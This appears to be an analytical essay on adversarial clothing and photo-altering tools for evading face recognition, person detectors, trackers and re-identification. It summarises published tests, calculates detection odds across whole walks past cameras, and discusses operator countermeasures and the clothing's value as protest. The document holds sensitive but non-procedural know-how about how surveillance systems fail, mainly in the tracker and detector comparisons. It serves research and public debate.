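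Masks were an easy case for vendors. Hundreds of millions of people wore them, so examples were plentiful, and a developer could make more by painting a plain shape over existing photographs, as NIST did. The failures were obvious because travellers got stuck at gates and owners couldn't unlock their phones. Nobody redesigned masks in response to the new algorithms. Computed patterns, by contrast, are rare and vary from one garment to the next. Their successes also go unnoticed, so few customers would ask a vendor to fix the problem.

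A computed pattern should be easier to learn than a mask in one respect, because a patterned coat leaves the wearer's head, legs and outline in view. The information a detector needs is still in the picture, and training only has to teach the detector to use it. A mask hides the nose and mouth, and no training can recover them, which probably explains why the leaders improved so little.

NIST tested only plain masks, but its July report says that patterned ones, including masks sold to thwart face recognition, might make it harder for software to locate the face. It also repeats a suggestion that someone who always wears the same patterned mask becomes easier to identify. Ngan and colleagues didn't want to encourage that line of work, but the suggestion applies directly to garments that each carry a unique print. A tool that recognizes the print could follow the garment's owner from camera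 to camera without using their face.

### Altered photographs and the side that can wait

The strongest evidence for the operator comes from tests of the photo-altering tools Fawkes and LowKey. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues played the role of a company that copies people's pictures from the web, using photographs of 530 celebrities. With an older face model, they misidentified 8% of the pictures of people who had altered nothing and 55% to 77% of those of people who had used one of the tools.

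Both tools are open to the public, so the company could adapt its model to them. The researchers ran the tools on photographs of half the celebrities and fine-tuned the model to produce similar lists of numbers for the altered and original pictures. Afterwards, the model made no more errors on users of the tools than on anyone else. This training is easier than ordinary adversarial training because the altered photographs don't change while the model learns.

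They also trained a separate detector of altered pictures and tested it on people it hadn't seen. It reached 99.8% precision (the share of its flags that were right) and 99.8% recall (the share of altered pictures it flagged). The test seems to have used as many altered pictures as unaltered ones, and precision would be much lower where altered pictures are rare. At the station described earlier, with 100,000 people and 10 wearers a day, the same error rates would give about 200 false flags for 10 correct ones. Those false flags would do almost no harm to a company that only discards flagged photographs.

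A company that knew nothing about the tools could just wait. The table shows whether each tool still worked against models trained without knowledge of it.

| Tool | Older face models | MagFace (March 2021) | CLIP fine-tuned on faces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fawkes, original (July 2020) | Only the one it targeted | No | No |
| Fawkes, update (April 2021) | Yes | No | No |
| LowKey (January 2021) | Yes | Yes | No |

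The Fawkes update failed against a model that had come out a month before it. It also did little for people who had already posted pictures altered with the original version. On one model, the error rate was 100% when all of a person's pictures carried the update, but 6% when half carried the original version. The CLIP model was slightly less accurate than the best model on ordinary pictures, so the researchers used it only when MagFace was unsure. Fewer than 2% of ordinary pictures then went through both models, and accuracy on ordinary pictures was at least as good as with MagFace alone.

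Waiting seems to work for detectors too. Winter and colleagues tested DINO, a recent transformer-based detector that had never trained on an attacked picture. Attacks computed on YOLOv3 and Faster R-CNN removed at most 27% of DINO's score, while all of them except PhantomSponges removed 67% to 96% of Faster R-CNN's. DINO was also more accurate on ordinary pictures, at 89.6% against 79.3%. An operator who buys a newer model for other reasons may get more protection from it than from months of collecting garments, at least until designers use it as a surrogate.

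The one defence left to photo users is to act together. In *FoggySight* (Evtimov, Sturmfels and Kohno, 2020), other people upload decoy photographs that face recognition software confuses with the person who needs protection, so the decoys crowd out that person's real pictures in a search. With enough strongly altered decoys, the method cut correct identification by Microsoft's Azure face service to under 10%, without access to its model. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues reply that a company can keep only photographs posted before such tools existed and match against those. Users also couldn't add decoys to a police gallery made from custody photographs.

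### Who moves second

Radiya-Dixit and colleagues limit their conclusion to photographs. They give two reasons why the company wins in that case. It acts after the user has committed to an alteration, and it can study a public tool while its own model stays secret. At the camera, they give the advantage to the evader, who can adapt last. But only the order of moves is reversed there. The operator can still study garments on public sale while its recognizer stays secret.

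The results for PubDef show how much that secrecy helps the defender. The figures below are its accuracy on CIFAR-10 against attackers who know progressively more about it.

| What the attacker learns about the defended model | Pictures classified correctly |
|---|---|
| Nothing, only public models | 88.6% |
| Scores from 100 queries | 55.2% |
| Scores from 1,000 queries | 8.8% |
| All its weights | 0% |

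Moving second lets an attacker win completely if they can see the defence, but helps little if they can't. Even the first row overstates the attacker's success, because it assumes that they happened to choose the best of 264 attacks. An evader on the street is in a similar position to the attacker in that row, since a single query can take weeks of walking past a camera. Adding random noise to the inputs, an existing defence against queries, raised PubDef's accuracy at 1,000 queries to 79.8% but lowered its accuracy on ordinary pictures to 88.9%.

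An invented example shows how much an evader loses by not knowing which model the operator is running. Pattern P hides its wearer from the vendor's current model in 60% of frames, but from an update trained on P in only 10%. Pattern Q hides its wearer from either model in 30% of frames. The evader thinks it equally likely that the operator has or hasn't installed the update. If they could check, they would wear P before the update and Q after it, and be hidden in 45% of frames on average. Since they can't, they do best by always wearing P, which averages 35%. If the update is already installed, they are hidden in only 10% of frames and have no way of noticing.

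The vendor may not know that P exists either, and an operator's footage is a poor way to find out. That matters less if P came from a public model, because the vendor can prepare for patterns made with public models without having seen one. The evader can still move faster, since a new shirt takes days to print and an operator may put off an update for months. But speed helps only if the evader knows when to change patterns and what to change to. Someone who wears a different public-model pattern every week may be wearing only patterns the vendor has already prepared for.

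An altered photograph has to defeat every model that anyone builds for as long as the face stays recognizable, but a coat usually has to defeat only the models that the operator runs before deleting the footage. If police save the clip as evidence, the coat may have to defeat later models too.

A designer with a copy of the camera's software can see the defence and test against it before anyone puts on a shirt, which is the position Radiya-Dixit and colleagues describe. noRecognition was in that position with its eleventh model, but its best published pattern failed in more than a third of the simulated tests. The designer loses this position at the next software update, which the vendor has no reason to announce.

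## From one missed frame to a whole walk past cameras

Researchers usually rate a pattern by the share of pictures in which a detector misses its wearer. Someone who crosses a station concourse appears in hundreds of pictures, and a single detection can be enough to start a record of them. Their chance of crossing undetected can therefore be far lower than the published rate, though it can be slightly higher if the system ignores occasional detections.

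### Ten views of one wearer

Let $m$ be the chance that the detector misses the wearer in one view. If the views are independent, the chance that it misses all $n$ of them is $m^n$. If the system acts only after $k$ detections, the wearer passes whenever there are fewer than $k$:

$$P(\text{pass})=\sum_{j=0}^{k-1}\binom{n}{j}(1-m)^{j}\,m^{\,n-j}$$

The table uses ten views and an assumed miss rate of either 90%, a round figure for a very good pattern, or 61.7%, taken from noRecognition's best result against a deployed camera's detector. The 61.7% is a share of simulated tests, not a rate per frame.

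| Miss rate per view | Never detected | Fewer than three detections | Either rule, if ten views count as two |
|---|---|---|---|
| 61.7% | 0.8% | 20% | 38% |
| 90% | 35% | 93% | 81% |

The last column drops the assumption of independence. Two frames a thirtieth of a second apart show the same creases from the same angle, so the detector will usually treat them alike. Suppose the ten views fall into two groups of five, and the detector finds the wearer in every view of a group or in none. The wearer passes only if the detector misses both groups, because one detected group supplies five detections, which is enough under either rule.

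Correlation helps the wearer of the weaker pattern under both rules. For the wearer of the better pattern, it raises the chance of never being detected from 35% to 81%, but lowers the chance of staying under three detections from 93% to 81%. That wearer can expect one detection in ten views on average. A single detection stays under the limit of three, but when detections come five at a time, the first group exceeds it.

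Viewing direction creates a more lasting correlation. Suppose a pattern always works from eleven of twelve directions and never from the twelfth. Its average success rate is 92%, which is also the chance of passing one camera that looks from a random direction. But a wearer whose route shows the cameras every side of the coat has no chance of passing them all. The garments that Huang and colleagues filmed failed at a few angles behind the wearer, the side a camera sees as a person walks away. *AdvTiles* (2026) reports a newer camouflage design that hid its filmed wearer more than 90% of the time at most angles. The success rate of an older design, AdvCaT, varied widely with the angle, and ordinary camouflage did almost nothing.

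### Whole walks on film

Zhou, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Physically Realistic Sequence-Level Adversarial Clothing for Robust Human-Detection Evasion*, designed a shirt, trousers and hat to evade detection throughout a walk. They simulated a walking figure in cloth that bends and swings, and lowered YOLOv3's confidence over the whole sequence, giving most weight to the frames where confidence was highest.

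They then printed the clothes and filmed them on a walking person, with a camera 2.5 to 3 metres up and about 3 metres away at the start. Each clip lasted about three seconds, or 180 frames. They filmed from twelve directions, twice indoors and twice outdoors, which gave 48 clips per outfit. A frame counted as a miss if the detector's confidence was below 0.3 or its box barely overlapped the person. A clip counted as a miss only if every frame in it was a miss.

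| Filmed outfit | Frames missed | Clips missed throughout |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | 86.2% | 39.6% |
| Optimized frame by frame | 71.3% | 4.2% |
| No patterned hat | 61.7% | 12.5% |
| No cloth simulation in the design | 56.6% | 2.1% |

If the 180 frames were independent, an outfit with an 86.2% miss rate per frame would go undetected for a whole clip about once in 400 billion attempts. It went undetected throughout 19 of the 48 clips, roughly what six independent views would give ($0.862^6=0.41$), so misses are correlated across frames. Part of that correlation comes from direction, because the outfit must have worked better from some of the twelve angles than from others. With only 48 clips, the true share of undetected clips could lie between about 27% and 54%.

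Of the two middle outfits, the one optimized frame by frame hid its wearer in more frames, but the one without a hat kept its wearer hidden throughout more clips, six compared with two. The difference is small enough that it could be chance, though it fits the purpose of the method, which was to remove the isolated frames in which the detector recovers. The outfit without a hat has a 61.7% miss rate, coincidentally the same as the first row of the earlier table, but its wearer stayed hidden for three seconds one time in eight.

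Zhou and colleagues also ran other detectors on the same videos, a test that is useful to an evader who relies on transfer. For these detectors, they report only the share of frames missed. Raising each share to the sixth power gives a rough estimate for whole clips, assuming the misses bunch together as they did with YOLOv3.

| Detector | Frames missed | Estimated clips missed throughout |
|---|---|---|
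| YOLOv3, used for the design | 86.2% | 41% (measured: 39.6%) |
| YOLOv8 | 84.1% | 35% |
| YOLOX | 80.9% | 28% |
| SSD | 69.6% | 11% |
| D-DETR | 62.8% | 6% |

By this estimate, the drop of 23 percentage points between YOLOv3 and D-DETR cuts the wearer's chance of walking past undetected to about a seventh. It is also unknown how often the detectors miss people in ordinary clothes, since the study's tables include no plain outfit.

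Each clip came from one camera. If a route passes three cameras and the results are independent, the full outfit's 39.6% chance of evading one camera becomes a 6% chance of evading all three. The chance would be higher if all three cameras saw the wearer from the front in the same light.

### How trackers fill the gaps

Systems that follow people also have rules for when to start and end a track. *Fooling Detection Alone is Not Enough* (Jia, Lu and colleagues, 2019) describes a recommended setting for video at 30 frames a second. The tracker opens a track after detections in six consecutive frames and deletes it after 60 frames without one. The six-frame rule filters out false detections, so it also protects a wearer who is detected only now and then. The 60-frame rule keeps a track open through gaps in detection, which works against a wearer who already has one.

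Jia and colleagues studied cars in digitally altered driving videos. They concluded that an attack that only erases detections needs a success rate above 98%, because it must succeed in 60 frames in a row. If frames were independent, even a success rate of 59 in 60 would erase all 60 detections only 36% of the time. Because misses cluster, an attack with a lower average success rate can also erase 60 in a row.

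*Towards Powerful and Practical Patch Attacks for 2D Object Detection* (2025) reports such a gap in a filmed test. A pedestrian wore a patterned A4 sheet on their chest while a camera filmed from an approaching car. Within 4 metres, the detector YOLOv4-tiny missed the pedestrian for more than two seconds straight, enough to cover the full 60 frames at 30 frames a second. When the pedestrian held a blank sheet, the detector found them with confidence above 0.9. The camera faced the pattern throughout, which a camera above a concourse would not do.

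Bunching hurts a wearer the system is not yet tracking. The next table gives the chance that a three-second walk, 90 frames at 30 frames a second, contains the six consecutive detections needed to open a track. The last column groups the frames into six blocks of 15 to match the six independent views estimated from the filmed clips.

| Miss rate per frame | Track opens, frames independent | Track opens, six blocks |
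|---|---|---|
| 61.7% | 15% | 94% |
| 90% | Less than 0.01% | 47% |

If frames were independent, the tracker's rule would protect the walker very well, because six chance detections rarely fall in a row. When the frames are grouped into six blocks, a single detected block is long enough to open a track, even though the detector's average is the same in both columns.

Huang and colleagues tested their own pattern against four trackers in simulated video. They don't define their tracking failure rate exactly, but the figures for plain clothing give a baseline.

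| Tracker | How it follows a person | Failure, plain clothing | Failure, AdvSerial | Longest gap with AdvSerial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ByteTrack | Links detected boxes, including weak ones | 8.46% | 89.46% | 47 frames |
| DeepSORT | Links boxes by position and appearance | 7.69% | 56.72% | 74 frames |
| QDTrack | Compares appearance over time | 14.62% | 29.23% | 13 frames |
| SiamRPN++ | Follows a marked image without a person detector | 4.62% | 6.15% | 8 frames |

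The pattern disrupted tracking most where the tracker depends on a detector's boxes. Even so, the longest gap against ByteTrack was 47 frames, which a tracker set to wait for 60 could bridge if it predicted the person's path well enough. SiamRPN++ instead starts from an image of the person that someone has marked and looks for a match in the next frame. A guard who notices the coat could mark its wearer and have such software follow them with hardly any interference from the pattern.

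A pattern can also leave the wearer visible but make the tracker misidentify them. Long, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *PapMOT*, computed patches that make the detector draw a false box almost on top of the person's own. The tracker may then attach the old identity to the false box and give the person a new number. They measured this effect as the number of identity changes divided by the maximum possible. In digital tests against ByteTrack on a standard set of pedestrian videos, their patch reached 79.5%, compared with 7.4% and 6.0% for two patterns designed only against detectors, one of them by Thys and colleagues.

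Patches made with one tracker and printed on a board 50 centimetres wide also caused identity changes in another tracker, so the effect can transfer. Plain white and black boards caused none. The patches worked only at distances between 0.8 and 4.1 metres, and generally only within 15 degrees of facing the camera. Such a patch may split a walker's route into pieces, but the system still counts a person in every piece.

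### Other cues to a person's identity

To link sightings from different cameras, an operator can use *re-identification*, software that matches pictures of one person by clothing and build. In *advPattern* (2019), patterns designed to defeat this matching cut the share of searches that ranked the right person first from 87.9% to 27.1%. *Generative Adversarial Patches for Physical Attacks on Cross-Modal Pedestrian Re-Identification* (2024) reports a filmed test of camouflage-style clothes against searches between infrared and ordinary pictures. Searches that started from an infrared picture lost, on average, 83.3% of their first-place accuracy, but only three people took part.

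Those patterns targeted the matching software. A coat made to defeat a person detector won't necessarily defeat matching, and its rare print may make matching easier, as NIST suggested could happen with someone who always wears the same patterned mask. If officers can search footage by typing in what the coat looks like, they also need no special software to look for it.

Gait recognition identifies people by how they walk, usually from the outline of the body or the movement of the joints. A pattern printed on clothing does not change the wearer's stride. The closest test here is in the Mozilla Foundation's review, where a pose program still found the wearer of patterned garments after the security camera had missed them. The program located the wearer but did not identify them, so the test shows only that the information a gait system needs can still be available despite the pattern.

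The face is a larger gap in most outfits. Zhou and colleagues found that a patterned hat contributed a great deal, probably because detectors rely heavily on the head, but a hat still leaves the face exposed to software that looks for faces. Biometric Update's *Designers take on facial recognition with adversarial fashion* reports that the vendor NtechLab claims its face recognition works despite clothing from the Italian brand Cap_able. NtechLab has a commercial interest in making that claim, but there is no obvious reason a knitted sweater would prevent face recognition.

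At night an operator may add thermal cameras, which record heat rather than colour. In the survey *Physical Adversarial Attacks on AI Surveillance Systems*, Dela Cruz, Santos and Navarro (2026) argue that a result on ordinary pictures is weak evidence about systems that combine thermal and colour cameras. Researchers have built heated and infrared clothing to evade thermal cameras, and some designs that affect both kinds. More broadly, Dela Cruz, Santos and Navarro argue that hiding someone in one frame has limited effect if the system recovers their identity later, so tests should report results over time, across sensors and in clothes a person could plausibly wear.

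Finally, people also watch the video, and they may notice a garment that software misses. A reporter for the Mozilla Foundation who tried on a Cap_able prototype expected it to attract attention from people in public, but not from software. Once an officer has found the wearer on any camera, they can follow the garment by eye through the rest of the footage.

### What partial success is worth

All of this is a problem for a wearer who must never be found, such as someone on a watchlist whom a single alert would expose. Others may only want to leave fewer entries in automatic logs, make themselves harder to search for, or protest. A pattern that fails often can still serve those aims.

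Suppose 1,000 marchers wear the full outfit from Zhou and colleagues' study, each passes three cameras, and the results are independent. If the outfit evades detection for a whole clip 39.6% of the time, as it did when filmed, the detector misses about 62 marchers on all three cameras and finds about 220 on all three. It finds the other 718 on one or two cameras. Of 3,000 possible sightings, about 1,188 are missing. If an officer needed to watch five minutes of video to fill each gap, the work would take 99 hours, while the same march in plain clothes would leave few gaps to fill. No marcher could count on being among the 62, but each missing sighting would be a small gain for someone who objects to the log itself.

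The argument holds only if the operator wants to reconstruct everyone's route and has to do it by hand. Running a stronger detector on the stored video would remove much of the manual work, and face recognition might supply names without a body detector. The argument also depends on many people wearing garments against recognition software. Yelo Pomelo, one of the sellers in the Mozilla Foundation's review, reported 3,400 sales on Etsy in six years, fewer than two a day worldwide, and not all of them were such garments.

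Designers defend adversarial clothing on both practical and political grounds. Rachele Didero, the founder of Cap_able, told the Mozilla Foundation that "citizens don't have the possibility in the physical world to opt out", and compared this with refusing cookies online. In The Week's *Adversarial clothing could be the new trend*, Nicole Scheller of Urban Privacy argues that such clothes can protect identity and, because they are so eye-catching, raise awareness. Nick Tidball of the clothing brand Vollebak values both the protection and the public statement, and says that if the clothing proved effective, "it could get political very quickly" and governments might ban it. Domus' *A fashion brand wants to make you invisible to AI surveillance systems* (2026) describes Cap_able's work as a political tool.

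Scheller's point implies a trade-off. An eye-catching coat works as a protest because people notice it, but that also helps a guard find it on a screen. The protest works whether or not the software fails, so it is not evidence for any claimed success rate.

Sceptics largely accept that the clothing works as protest but doubt that it protects the wearer. Jennifer Bell, a researcher quoted by Schneier, says that nobody has properly tested these products but calls fashion "a visible sign of resistance". Digital Trends also finds the clothing more convincing as protest than as protection. Critics cited in the Mozilla Foundation's review add that the clothing does nothing about the data that companies collect online.

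Schneier fears that the clothes are "mostly security theater" and that people will rely on them by mistake. In the filmed results, an outfit that hides its wearer in 39.6% of clips leaves 60.4% in which the detector finds them at least once. At that rate, a wearer who feels protected and walks past two-thirds more cameras is recorded as often as in plain clothes.
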